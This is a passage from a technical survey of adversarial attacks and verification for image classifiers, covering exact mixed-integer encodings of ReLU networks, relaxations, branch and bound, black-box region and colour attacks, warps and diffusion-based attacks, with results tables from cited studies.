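An attacker using gradients can't rule out a better adversarial example elsewhere in the allowed set. For some networks, an attacker can rule this out by encoding every layer as constraints in the optimisation problem. The method suits networks built from linear layers and ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Convolutions, average pooling and (after training) batch normalisation are all linear, so most of the difficulty comes from the ReLUs.

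### One ReLU as a set of constraints

Let $v$ be the input to a ReLU and $h$ its output, and suppose $v$ stays between $l$ and $u$ for every image in the allowed set. Tjeng and colleagues add a switch variable $a$, which is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off, and require

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge v,\qquad h\le u\,a,\qquad h\le v-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

The bounds on $h$ force it to equal 0 when $a=0$ and $v$ when $a=1$. The remaining constraints ensure that $a$ matches the sign of $v$. A ReLU is always on if $l\ge 0$ and always off if $u\le 0$, so only the other ReLUs, called unstable, need a switch.

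These constraints, together with the linear layers, the pixel limits and the requirement of a wrong label, form a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Minimising the perturbation's $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_1$ size keeps the objective and constraints linear, while minimising its $\ell_2$ size makes the objective quadratic. A solver that runs to completion returns the smallest perturbation or, if given a fixed limit on perturbation size, either an adversarial image within that limit or a proof that none exists. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs.

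### Relaxing the switch

If $a$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the mixed-integer program becomes a linear program, which is much easier to solve. But the ReLU can then produce outputs that the real one can't. Take $l=-1$, $u=1$ and an input of 0. The true output is 0, but the constraints now say only that $h\le a$ and $h\le 1-a$, so $a=0.5$ allows an output of up to 0.5. In general, the relaxed constraints amount to

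$$\max(v,0)\;\le\; h\;\le\;\frac{u\,(v-l)}{u-l}.$$

The upper limit is a straight line from 0 at $v=l$ to $u$ at $v=u$, and the allowed pairs fill the triangle between this line and the ReLU. The largest error is $-ul/(u-l)$, at $v=0$.

A toy network shows what this does to an attack. Let $d$ be the change to a single pixel, anywhere from −1 to 1 (ignoring the pixel range), and let the true class lead its rival by

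$$0.3-\operatorname{ReLU}(d)+\operatorname{ReLU}(2d).$$

The second ReLU always outputs twice as much as the first, so the lead never drops below 0.3 and no attack can succeed. The relaxation allows the two outputs to vary separately. At $d=0$, which is the original image, the first ReLU can output 0.5 and the second 0, which gives a lead of −0.2. In the relaxed problem, the original image therefore counts as misclassified. The optimum of −0.2 is still a valid lower bound on the true lead, but a negative bound cannot rule out an attack. With a budget of 0.4 instead of 1, the first ReLU can output at most 0.2 at $d=0$. The bound rises to 0.1, which proves that the image is safe.

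Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, used this kind of proof to train networks that are provably robust within a budget. The toy network's error comes from relaxing each ReLU separately. Adding the constraint that one output is twice the other would remove the error. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, suggest stronger relaxations that similarly constrain groups of ReLUs jointly.

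On real networks, the relaxation's error grows quickly with the perturbation budget. Li and colleagues computed relaxed bounds on the true class's lead for ten MNIST images. The best of three bounding methods was off by about 7% of the true minimum at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01, and by five times the true minimum at 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues found that, for small networks trained without regard to the relaxation, the largest $\ell_\infty$ radius that relaxations could certify was less than half the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation.

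Relaxations matter for exact solvers too, because a mixed-integer solver works by relaxing the switches it hasn't yet fixed. Tighter values of $l$ and $u$ shrink the triangles without changing the exact problem's solutions. On an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs and a budget of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found that the choice of these bounds changed the average solve time more than a thousandfold. Their full method took 3.5 seconds per image. It took 58 seconds when they computed $l$ and $u$ over all valid images instead of only those within the budget, and 4,598 seconds when they replaced $l$ and $u$ by $-M$ and $M$, with $M$ the larger of the two magnitudes. For a ReLU with $l=-1$ and $u=0.1$, that replacement raises the largest relaxation error from 0.09 to 0.5.

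### Staying inside one linear region

The opposite approach is to fix every switch at its value for the original image. The search then covers only images that turn the same ReLUs on and off. Within that region the network is linear, so finding the nearest image with a chosen wrong label is a linear program (for the $\ell_\infty$ size). Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, call this a convex restriction. (Their printed formula for the restricted ReLU swaps the outputs for on and off, evidently a misprint.)

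If each ReLU is fixed in the on or off state it has at the original image, any solution is a real adversarial example, at least before rounding to whole brightness levels, but a closer one may exist where the ReLUs are in different states. Suppose the true class leads by $1+d-10\operatorname{ReLU}(d-0.2)$, where $d$ is the change to the input. The ReLU is off at $d=0$, and if it is kept off, the lead reaches zero only at $d=-1$. In the actual network, the ReLU turns on when $d$ passes 0.2, and the lead reaches zero at $d=1/3$. The restriction therefore gives a smallest change of 1, three times the true value.

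In 2016 Bastani and colleagues tried the linear program on LeNet, a small convolutional network for MNIST, with a budget of 20 of the 255 brightness levels. It targeted only the class with the second-highest score and found adversarial examples for 7.15% of the test images. The L-BFGS penalty attack of Szegedy and colleagues found them for 1.32%, and the fast gradient sign method for 0.01%. The linear program and L-BFGS both took about 1.5 seconds per image. The linear program would have taken over two minutes with all its constraints included from the start, so Bastani and colleagues left out most of the inequality constraints and added them back only when a solution violated them. On a 23-layer CIFAR-10 network, the linear program took 10 to 15 seconds per image and found adversarial examples for 61.5% of the images.

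They also retrained LeNet on the L-BFGS examples. The share of vulnerable images fell from 1.32% to 0.99% when measured by L-BFGS, but only from 7.15% to 6.97% when measured by the linear program. Retraining on the linear program's examples reduced the linear program's figure to 5.03%. These baselines are weak by later standards, so we can't tell from this experiment whether one linear region is enough to compete with a modern gradient attack. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, later optimised over several regions instead of one.

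### Gradient attacks against the true optimum

Carlini and colleagues got their exact minima from Reluplex, a verifier that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves there is none. They started from the perturbation that Carlini and Wagner's attack found and narrowed the distance by binary search to a precision of 0.001. Many searches ran out of time, even though the MNIST network was small, with 24 neurons in each layer and about 20,000 weights. Under $\ell_1$, where each of the 784 pixels needs an extra ReLU to encode its absolute change, only six of 90 searches finished, compared with 38 under $\ell_\infty$.

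A copy of the network trained on PGD examples was easier to analyse, with 81 searches finishing under $\ell_\infty$ and 64 under $\ell_1$. Carlini and colleagues could not explain why. The exact minima were on average 11.6% smaller than the attack's results in $\ell_\infty$, the same gap as for the ordinary network, and 6.3% smaller in $\ell_1$. These averages leave out the searches that timed out, where the gap could be larger. In the 35 cases that finished on both networks, the true minimum rose from 0.039 to 0.165 on average, although it fell in seven of them. On average, then, the training made the network more robust on these images rather than only making the attack less effective.

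The mixed-integer program was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, which let Tjeng and colleagues test whole datasets. The table gives the $\ell_\infty$ error rates they found in 2017, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. "Highest possible" counts every image that the solver left undecided as an error.

| Network, training method | Budget | ReLUs (unstable) | PGD error | Exact search | Highest possible | Mean time |
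|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, PGD | 0.1 | 400 (55) | 9.03% | 9.74% | 9.74% | 3.7 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional, linear relaxation | 0.1 | 4,804 (121) | 4.11% | 4.38% | 4.38% | 3.5 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional, PGD | 0.1 | 4,804 (546) | 4.10% | 4.21% | 7.21% | 136 s |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, semidefinite relaxation | 0.1 | 500 (298) | 11.51% | 14.36% | 30.81% | 312 s |
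| MNIST, large convolutional, linear relaxation | 0.3 | 48,064 (576) | 19.70% | 24.12% | 24.19% | 99 s |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, linear relaxation | 2/255 | 6,244 (371) | 48.23% | 49.84% | 50.20% | 22 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual, linear relaxation | 8/255 | 107,496 (1,906) | 76.52% | 77.29% | 77.60% | 15 s |

The total number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of solving time. The two small convolutional MNIST networks have identical architectures, but the one trained on PGD examples has more than four times as many unstable ReLUs and took almost 40 times as long. For the PGD-trained network, the solver could rule out only three rival classes before the search began, compared with six or seven for the other. The residual network averaged only 15 seconds despite having nearly 2,000 unstable ReLUs, because it misclassifies 73% of the images without any attack, which leaves few that need a search.

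PGD tended to miss images whose closest adversarial example was only just within the budget. Tjeng and colleagues explain that when nearly all of the allowed set is safe, gradient steps probably lead to an adversarial example from only a small share of starting points. They point out that a network could therefore look robust to PGD and still be vulnerable if training pushed its adversarial examples out to just inside the budget.

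The 2026 method of Li and colleagues keeps the encoding exact without using whole-number variables. It writes each ReLU's input as $p-q$ and its output as $p$, with $p,q\ge 0$ and $pq=0$. At least one of $p$ and $q$ must be zero, so $p$ is exactly the ReLU's output. Unlike a solution of the relaxed problem, any point that satisfies these constraints (within a tiny numerical tolerance) corresponds to a real image and the network's real output for it. But the solver is local, so on its own it can't prove that no better attack exists. On their CIFAR-10 network, the mixed-integer solver typically took about 100 times as long once an image had more than roughly 120 unstable ReLUs, and many of its runs reached the 2,500-second limit.

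### Searching over patterns of switches

Branch and bound picks an unstable ReLU, splits the problem into one part where it is on and one where it is off, and computes a relaxed bound for each. If the bound proves that the true class stays ahead throughout a part, the search can discard that part; otherwise it splits it again. In the toy network with a lead of $0.3-\operatorname{ReLU}(d)+\operatorname{ReLU}(2d)$, one split is enough. For $d\le 0$ both ReLUs are off and the lead is 0.3, and for $d\ge 0$ the lead is $0.3+d$.

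Current verifiers use an even looser relaxation than the triangle because it takes less computation. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes how they keep the upper line but replace the two lower limits with a single line through the origin, whose slope they adjust between 0 and 1. A graphics processor can pass such lines from layer to layer for thousands of subproblems at once, without a linear-programming solver.

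Verifiers usually split the part with the worst bound first, which gives a wide, shallow search tree. That suits proofs, but an attacker needs to get all the way down to one complete pattern of switches that contains an adversarial example. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, designed BaB-Attack to do this. It begins by collecting near misses from PGD, images that are still correctly classified but close to the boundary, and then runs two searches in parallel:

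- The top-down search splits on eight ReLUs at a time, which turns each part into 256 smaller ones. It discards the parts proved safe and samples a few of the rest, favouring those with the lowest bounds. In the most promising parts, it fixes any switch on which all the near misses agree and passes the remaining problem to a mixed-integer solver.
- The bottom-up search starts from a near miss, frees the switches on which the near misses disagree, keeps the others fixed and solves the resulting small mixed-integer program.

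Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack on images for which AutoAttack and two kinds of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, had found no adversarial example. A leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, had also failed on these images. BaB-Attack and an ordinary mixed-integer solver each had up to an hour per image. Mean times include only the images on which the method finished.

| Network | Undecided images | Solved by mixed-integer solver | Solved by BaB-Attack | Mean time, solver | Mean time, BaB-Attack |
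|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 47 | 20 | 20 | 66 s | 36 s |
| MNIST B | 616 | 20 | 32 | 2,210 s | 167 s |
| CIFAR-10 C | 151 | 3 | 3 | 989 s | 55 s |
| CIFAR-10 D | 265 | 1 | 1 | 867 s | 96 s |
| CIFAR-10 E | 914 | 3 | 6 | 1,852 s | 108 s |
| CIFAR-10 F | 1,207 | 9 | 26 | 938 s | 66 s |

Square, which uses random search instead of gradients, was the best of six other attacks on the pixels, but it found adversarial examples for only seven of these images, even with 7,000 queries and 20 restarts. On MNIST B, the top-down search without fixed switches found six adversarial examples, and adding the bottom-up search raised this to 31. So most of the successes started from a failed gradient attack that had nearly succeeded but had some switches wrong.

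BaB-Attack finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, but it changes the robustness figures very little. Over the six networks, it found adversarial examples for 88 of 3,200 undecided images, while attacks that need less computation had already succeeded on 13,430. On network F, it lowered the measured robust accuracy from 21.07% to 20.81%. The verifier could prove only 9.00% of the images safe, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 9.00% and 20.81%. The networks were small, with two convolutional layers and, going by the listed layers, between about 50,000 and 215,000 parameters. Zhang and colleagues say the attack is not meant for large vision models.

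### Network sizes in 2025 and 2026

Verifiers are now tested on much larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a main track that included residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters for CIFAR-100 and 3.6 million for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The extended track went up to VGG16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters. The VGG16 problems ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 entries of the image. The vision transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, and the attacker's budget was 1/255.

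The organisers set these sizes, and a tool that accepts a network may still time out on many of its images. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound, and uses a mixed-integer program only for smaller networks. For a purely exact search, the number of unstable ReLUs still matters more than the number of parameters. In Li and colleagues' 2026 timings, the practical limit for a general mixed-integer solver was between 100 and 200 unstable ReLUs on their CIFAR-10 network, which classifies only 57% of clean images correctly.

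## Searching over warps, colours, image regions or generator inputs

An exact encoding rewrites the network. An attacker can also rewrite the image, as a function $x'=T(s)$ of some other variable $s$, and search over $s$ instead of the pixels. The variable might be a coarse grid of brightness changes, a field of small displacements, a table of colour replacements or the input of an image generator. The tanh substitution for the pixel range is a simple case, with one variable per pixel value. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, write the general problem as

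$$\max_s\; L(T(s),y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(T(s),x)\le\epsilon,$$

where $D$ is the distance that defines the budget. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the new variable is

$$\nabla_s L = J^\top\,\nabla_{x'}L,$$

where the matrix $J$ records how fast each pixel value of $x'$ changes with each entry of $s$. A white-box attacker gets this gradient by continuing the backward pass from the image through $T$.

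Suppose four pixels share one variable that raises or lowers them all by the same amount, and the loss has slopes of 3, −1, 2 and −2 with respect to the four pixels. The slope with respect to the shared variable is their sum, 2. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, moving the four pixels together raises the loss by about $2\epsilon$, while moving each in its own best direction raises it by about $8\epsilon$. This search is a restriction because the shared variable can produce only some of the images in the norm ball.

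Other choices of $T$ can produce images outside the ball. If a warp moves the border between a black and a white area by one pixel, the pixels along the border change by the full brightness range, about 32 times what an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 permits. A misclassification found this way is not evidence about robustness within that budget.

### Why fewer variables help without gradients

A white-box attacker gets the gradient for every pixel from one backward pass, so searching over fewer variables saves little computation and may exclude the best perturbations. A black-box attacker sees only the classifier's output scores and must estimate the gradient from queries. For a 224-by-224 colour image, testing one value at a time takes 150,528 queries per gradient. Searching over a 50-by-50 grid of colour changes, enlarged to the size of the image, reduces this to 7,500.

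Random probing follows a similar rule. Let $g$ be the gradient over $d$ pixel values. Along a random direction of length 1, the squared slope averages $\lVert g\rVert_2^2/d$. If the attacker draws directions only from an $m$-dimensional subspace that contains a share $\rho$ of the gradient's squared length, the average is $\rho\lVert g\rVert_2^2/m$. The subspace is better whenever $\rho$ exceeds $m/d$. For the 50-by-50 grid, $m/d$ is about 5%, so the grid helps even if it keeps only a tenth of the gradient's squared length.

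Low-frequency searches use the same idea. The discrete cosine transform expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns, and the attacker adjusts only the coarsest ones. With 28 frequencies in each direction and three colour channels, the search has 2,352 variables. The transform preserves Euclidean length, so an $\ell_2$ budget on the coefficients is the same budget on the perturbation, apart from the effect of clipping pixel values to the valid range.

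### Flipping whole regions

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) searches the $\ell_\infty$ ball by changing one square of the image at a time. The attack starts from vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour channel of each stripe shifted by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random. At each step it picks a random square, sets the shift in each colour channel inside it to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, and keeps the change if the true class's lead shrinks. Each attempt takes one query. On a 224-pixel image, the squares start about 50 pixels wide and shrink to 3 by the end of a 10,000-query run.

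Except at pixels near black or white, every perturbation the attack tries is a corner of the $\ell_\infty$ ball. As with the fast gradient sign method, this restriction barely weakens the attack if the network is close to linear within the budget.

Andriushchenko and colleagues explain the choice of squares by how convolutional networks process an image. A change affects the output of a first-layer filter most when it covers the filter's whole window. If the attacker may change 36 pixels, a 3-by-3 filter fits inside a 6-by-6 square in 16 positions, a 4-by-9 rectangle in 14 and a 3-by-12 rectangle in 10. Scattered pixels may not cover the whole window in any position.

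In 2019 they tested each part of the design on 1,000 ImageNet images and an ordinary ResNet-50, with $\epsilon=0.05$. Every version fooled the network on every image, so only the number of queries differed:

| Changed area | Signs | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | separate for each value | stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | one per colour channel | stripes | 339 | 53 |
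| Square | separate for each value | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | one per colour channel | stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per colour channel | random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per colour channel | stripes | 73 | 11 |

The budget is the same in every row, so the more than fivefold saving comes from better steps.

Square Attack can also outperform gradient-based attacks under the same constraint. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on an MNIST network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, using an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5. PGD with 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 36.0%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. Both searched the same allowed set, so PGD overestimated robust accuracy by at least 33.6 percentage points.

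*Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) uses a clustering algorithm to group neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches called superpixels. The attack starts with every value shifted by $+\epsilon$, flips the sign of the shift in one patch and one colour channel at a time, and keeps the flip unless the loss falls. It first divides the image into at most 4 patches and, after trying them all, repeats the process with at most 16, then 64, then 256. With three colour channels, these stages take up to 12, 48, 192 and 768 queries. At these maximums, a run of 1,000 queries ends just before the attack finishes the 256-patch stage.

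Oe and colleagues compared Superpixel Attack with four other region-based attacks on 19 ImageNet networks, most of them trained to resist attacks, at $\epsilon=4/255$. They counted images that a network already got wrong as successes. After 1,000 iterations, Superpixel Attack was the strongest on all 19 networks, with an error rate that averaged 2.1 percentage points above that of the next-best attack. On one robust ResNet-50, the error rate was 50.2%, compared with 47.0% for the next-best attack and 46.7% for Square Attack. After 100 iterations the average lead was 1.65 points, although SignHunter, which flips horizontal bands of the image, was stronger on a ResNet-50 with standard training.

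These comparisons change both the patches and the order of the search, but a separate test on a ResNet-18 kept the search fixed and varied only the clustering. Compact patches of fairly uniform colour worked best, so the shape of the patches seems to matter. Computing the patches took less time than the passes through the network.

### Consensus-based and global optimisers

Consensus-based optimisation keeps a population of candidates $s_1,\dots,s_N$ instead of one current point. If $f(s)$ is the quantity to minimise, the candidates' consensus is the weighted average

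$$c=\frac{\sum_n s_n\,e^{-\alpha f(s_n)}}{\sum_n e^{-\alpha f(s_n)}},$$

which is close to the best candidate when $\alpha$ is large. Every candidate moves towards $c$ and then takes a random step whose size depends on its distance from $c$, so the search narrows as the candidates come together. Roith and colleagues compared this method with natural evolution strategies (NES), which estimate a gradient from random samples around a single point.

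In a targeted attack on CIFAR-10 over all 3,072 pixel values at $\epsilon=0.05$, the consensus method and NES both succeeded on every image, using an average of 494 and 1,823 queries respectively. For ImageNet, Roith and colleagues ran untargeted attacks at the same $\epsilon$ with several search variables and up to 10,000 queries. The table gives results for Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, in that order. The query averages cover successful runs only, and the last row repeats the 2019 results of Andriushchenko and colleagues.

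| Method and variable | Failures (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| NES, low-resolution grid | 1.6 / 0.2 / 0.1 | 1,388 / 1,044 / 729 |
| Consensus, low-resolution grid | 1.5 / 0.1 / 0.01 | 417 / 250 / 140 |
| Consensus, sizes and positions of 50 squares | 20.9 / 9.5 / 4.5 | 380 / 293 / 182 |
| Consensus, all pixels, square-shaped random steps | 1.2 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 227 / 96 / 40 |
| Square Attack | 0.3 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 197 / 73 / 31 |

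The attack in the third row has only 150 variables and by far the most failures. Its squares have fixed colours, so it can reach only a small part of the norm ball. The attack in the fourth row searches over every pixel value but changes them in squares, and it almost matches Square Attack. An attacker can therefore get most of the benefit of searching over few variables by using well-shaped steps, while still searching the whole allowed set.

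The consensus method did worse than NES on harder problems. In targeted attacks on Inception v3 with up to 100,000 queries, it failed on 3.5% of images, compared with 1.7% for NES. In a low-frequency search on the ResNet-50 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, it succeeded on 33.7% of images, compared with 91.8% for NES. Random steps that changed one frequency at a time raised the consensus method's success rate to 77.0%.

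NES has a different weakness when the attacker may change only one pixel. The five variables are the pixel's two coordinates and three colour values. The coordinates are rounded to a whole pixel, so the loss is flat almost everywhere in those two variables. By default, NES samples positions about 0.001 of the image's width apart, less than a quarter of a pixel, so it would rarely detect a change in the loss from moving the pixel. On AlexNet, NES succeeded on 1.7% of images, compared with 15.0% for the consensus method and 15.4% for differential evolution, another population method.

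Long black-box searches can also compete with gradient-based attacks. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues at $\epsilon=0.3$, robust accuracy was 89.62% under PGD, 88.53% under the consensus method and 88.25% under Square Attack. The last two are black-box attacks and could use up to a million queries per image.

*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* tests seven general-purpose optimisers on attacks that treat every pixel value as a variable. They include a genetic algorithm and four versions of differential evolution, all with default settings. Each run could test up to 250,000 candidates, 500 in each of 500 rounds. On CIFAR-10 the best success rate in any setting was 5% at $\epsilon=0.01$ and 82% at $\epsilon=0.1$. On ImageNet no optimiser succeeded at 0.01, and the best reached 90% at 0.1. The ImageNet rates are all multiples of 5%,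 which suggests a sample of only 20 images.

The optimisers maximised the classifier's loss minus a penalty on the size of the perturbation. Without the penalty, every success on CIFAR-10 came at the first step, evidently from the random perturbations that started the run. At $\epsilon=0.1$, the genetic algorithm's success rate rose from 25% without the penalty to 82% with a moderate penalty weight. The penalty can't add adversarial examples to the allowed set, so the whole gain comes from how the algorithm searches that set. The low success rates suggest that many queries don't make up for steps poorly suited to images, though there was no comparison with Square Attack.

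### Moving pixels instead of changing their values

In stAdv, the attack of Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, the variable is a displacement $(\Delta u_i,\Delta v_i)$ for each pixel $i$. The attacked image takes its value at pixel $i$ from the displaced point $(u_i,v_i)$ in the original. That point usually lies between pixels, so the attack averages the four around it:

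$$x'_i=\sum_q x_q\,(1-|u_i-u_q|)(1-|v_i-v_q|).$$

For a horizontal move between two pixels with values $a$ and $b$, a displacement of $t$ gives $(1-t)a+tb$. The slope is $b-a$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta u_i}=(b-a)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_i}.$$

Where neighbouring pixels have the same value, this is zero and a small warp does not change the image. Xiao and colleagues indeed found that the largest displacements were usually near the edges of objects.

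The attack has no fixed budget. It minimises the capped logit margin of Carlini and Wagner plus a penalty on the differences between neighbouring displacements:

$$\tau\sum_p\sum_{q\in N(p)}\sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2+(\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2},$$

where $N(p)$ contains the neighbours of pixel $p$. Shifting the whole picture by any distance costs nothing, because all the displacements are equal. The penalty doesn't guarantee a smooth warp either. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that such attacks tend to rearrange pixels locally in a few places, whatever the value of $\tau$, and limits the size of the displacements instead. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2020) sets separate limits on displacement and smoothness, which turns the problem back into one with a definite allowed set.

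In 2018, Xiao and colleagues' warping attack, stAdv, succeeded on at least 98.8% of images against undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They used L-BFGS with a line search, which takes at least one forward and one backward pass per step. The warp itself adds little computation. Against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-32 trained on PGD examples, stAdv succeeded 49.2% of the time, compared with 21.4% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Xiao and colleagues seem to have made these images on undefended networks and then tested them on defended ones. If so, the figures measure how well the examples transfer, and a direct attack could do better, as it did against a blur filter. The filter restored the correct label on roughly half of the warped CIFAR-10 images, but stAdv succeeded almost every time once the attack was adapted to the filter.

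### One replacement for each colour

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) searches over functions that replace each colour in the image with another. Pixels that start with the same colour must end with the same colour, so the attacker can tint a plain wall uniformly but can't add noise to it.

Their attack, ReColorAdv, stores a replacement for each colour in a three-dimensional grid and interpolates between the eight nearest grid points for colours in between. The slope for a grid point is a weighted sum of the slopes for all pixels with similar colours. The preferred grid has 16 by 32 by 32 points in CIELUV, a colour space in which distances roughly match perceived differences. This gives 49,152 variables, 16 times the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, although most grid points have no effect because they are far from any colour in the image. The attack limits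 the shift of each grid colour to 0.06 along each axis, on a scale from 0 to 1, and penalises differences between the shifts of neighbouring colours.

Laidlaw and Feizi tested this attack, stAdv, and a pixel attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, alone and in combination. Every attack ran for 300 steps, or about 600 queries per image. The table gives the 2019 accuracies on CIFAR-10 in per cent. TRADES is a training method designed to defend against norm-bounded attacks.

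| Network | No attack | Pixels | Colours | Warp | Colours and warp | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.2 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Trained against pixel attacks | 84.8 | 30.6 | 50.6 | 16.0 | 11.7 | 2.2 |
| TRADES | 84.4 | 53.6 | 59.2 | 26.6 | 17.5 | 5.7 |
| Trained against colours and pixels together | 88.5 | 7.5 | 19.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 4.6 |

Colour changes alone did less damage to the two norm-trained networks than the pixel attack, while warps did more. Combining all three removed almost all of both networks' robustness.

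Combining attacks creates images that none of them could produce alone. If an attacker can darken a whole image by up to 10% and then change each pixel by up to 0.03, two grey pixels with a value of 0.5 can become 0.48 and 0.45. The pixel changes alone couldn't do this, because the second pixel moved by 0.05, and darkening alone would have kept the two equal. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that this happens for any grey-scale image that isn't too dark, provided the brightness limit is larger than the pixel limit.

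### When a higher success rate means a better search

The table can't show whether stAdv searches better than the pixel attack, because the two attacks search different sets of images. On the TRADES network, the warp left 26.6% accuracy and the pixel attack left 53.6%, but a perfect solver for the pixel problem might still leave 50%, and a poor solver for the warp problem might leave 27%. Doubling the pixel budget or raising the smoothness penalty could reverse the order without any change to either algorithm. The two limits can't be made equal either, because there is no way to convert a brightness change of 8/255 into a displacement of half a pixel.

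Comparing two attacks can still reveal a poor search when one attack's allowed set contains the other's, as it did for the capped $\ell_1$ attacks. In the last row of the table, accuracy was 2.7% under the warp alone and 4.6% under all three attacks together. The combined attack could have used the same warps without changing colours or pixel values, so it must have missed adversarial examples for at least 1.9% of the images. Its larger set of permitted changes made the search harder.

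### Inputs to an image generator

An image generator $G$ turns a list of numbers $z$, called a latent code, into a picture. The attacker finds a code that approximately reproduces the original image, then changes the code until the classifier mislabels $G(z)$. A small change in $z$ can alter the background or an object's texture or shape, so even a strict limit on the change in $z$ puts no fixed limit on the change in pixel values.

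The most recent attacks of this kind use diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise over many steps. The chain rule then multiplies the matrices of all the steps:

$$\nabla_z L=J_1^\top J_2^\top\cdots J_K^\top\,\nabla_{x'}L.$$

With 50 steps, computing one exact gradient takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes through the denoising network, which is often much larger than the classifier. The query count would be only two, because it covers only passes through the attacked classifier. Running time is therefore a fairer measure of the computation these attacks require.

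Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested three diffusion attacks with different ways of staying near the original:

- DiffAttack changes the latent code and uses the diffusion model's internal attention maps to preserve the layout of the picture.
- AdvPP draws samples that the classifier gives a wrong label and that a generative model considers close in meaning to the original.
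- ACA limits the change in the latent code, and replaces the exact gradient through the denoising steps with a cheaper approximation.

They also tested three attacks on colour. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation, cAdv steers a network that colours pictures, and Natural Color Fool recolours parts of the scene with colours typical of the objects there. They ran the attacks against a ResNet-50 trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 4/255, using 2,966 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. Then 346 people rated original and attacked images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

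| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

The strongest attack made the most obvious changes, and the weakest made the least obvious ones. Natural Color Fool's 92.2% is therefore at least partly due to how much it changes the image, and isn't evidence of a better search. To pass as unmodified, an attack's images needed an average rating within 0.2 of the originals, and none of the six attacks came close.

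### Perceptual distances and human checks

A learned perceptual distance is an attempt to put a budget on visible change. It compares what another network computes from the two images:

$$D(x,x')=\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert,$$

where $\phi$ stands for that network's internal activations. The search variable can still be the pixels, since only the constraint is new. But the allowed set no longer has a simple shape, so there is no closed-form projection, and each check of the budget takes a pass through the second network.

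Laidlaw and Feizi used a distance of this type, LPIPS, to measure finished attacks. For a given error rate, combining colour and pixel changes gave the lowest LPIPS distance. It is uncertain whether people would also see this combination as the smallest change. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 measures of the difference between two images with human ratings they had collected. Even the best measure, TOPIQ, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with the ratings, and its correlation was close to zero for the cAdv, AdvPP and ACA attacks. An attacker who stays within a limit on such a measure may still produce an obviously altered picture.

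Xiao and colleagues got a much better result with human judges in 2018. They showed 93 participants an original ImageNet picture and its warped version side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. Participants chose the warped picture 47% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. However, the attack targeted an ordinary Inception v3, which small warps can fool. Fooling a robust network takes larger changes, and Fazlija and colleagues suggest this is one reason the colour attacks in their study looked worse than in the original papers.

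Neither study asked people what the pictures showed. Fazlija and colleagues define a valid adversarial example as one that people would still put in the original class, but their participants rated only signs of modification. This matters most for ACA, which the researchers describe as producing new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, with the main object often drawn abstractly. If people wouldn't recognise the object either, the classifier's new label isn't clearly an error, and ACA's 42.8% success rate may include such cases.

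## Measuring a change by how far pixel mass moves

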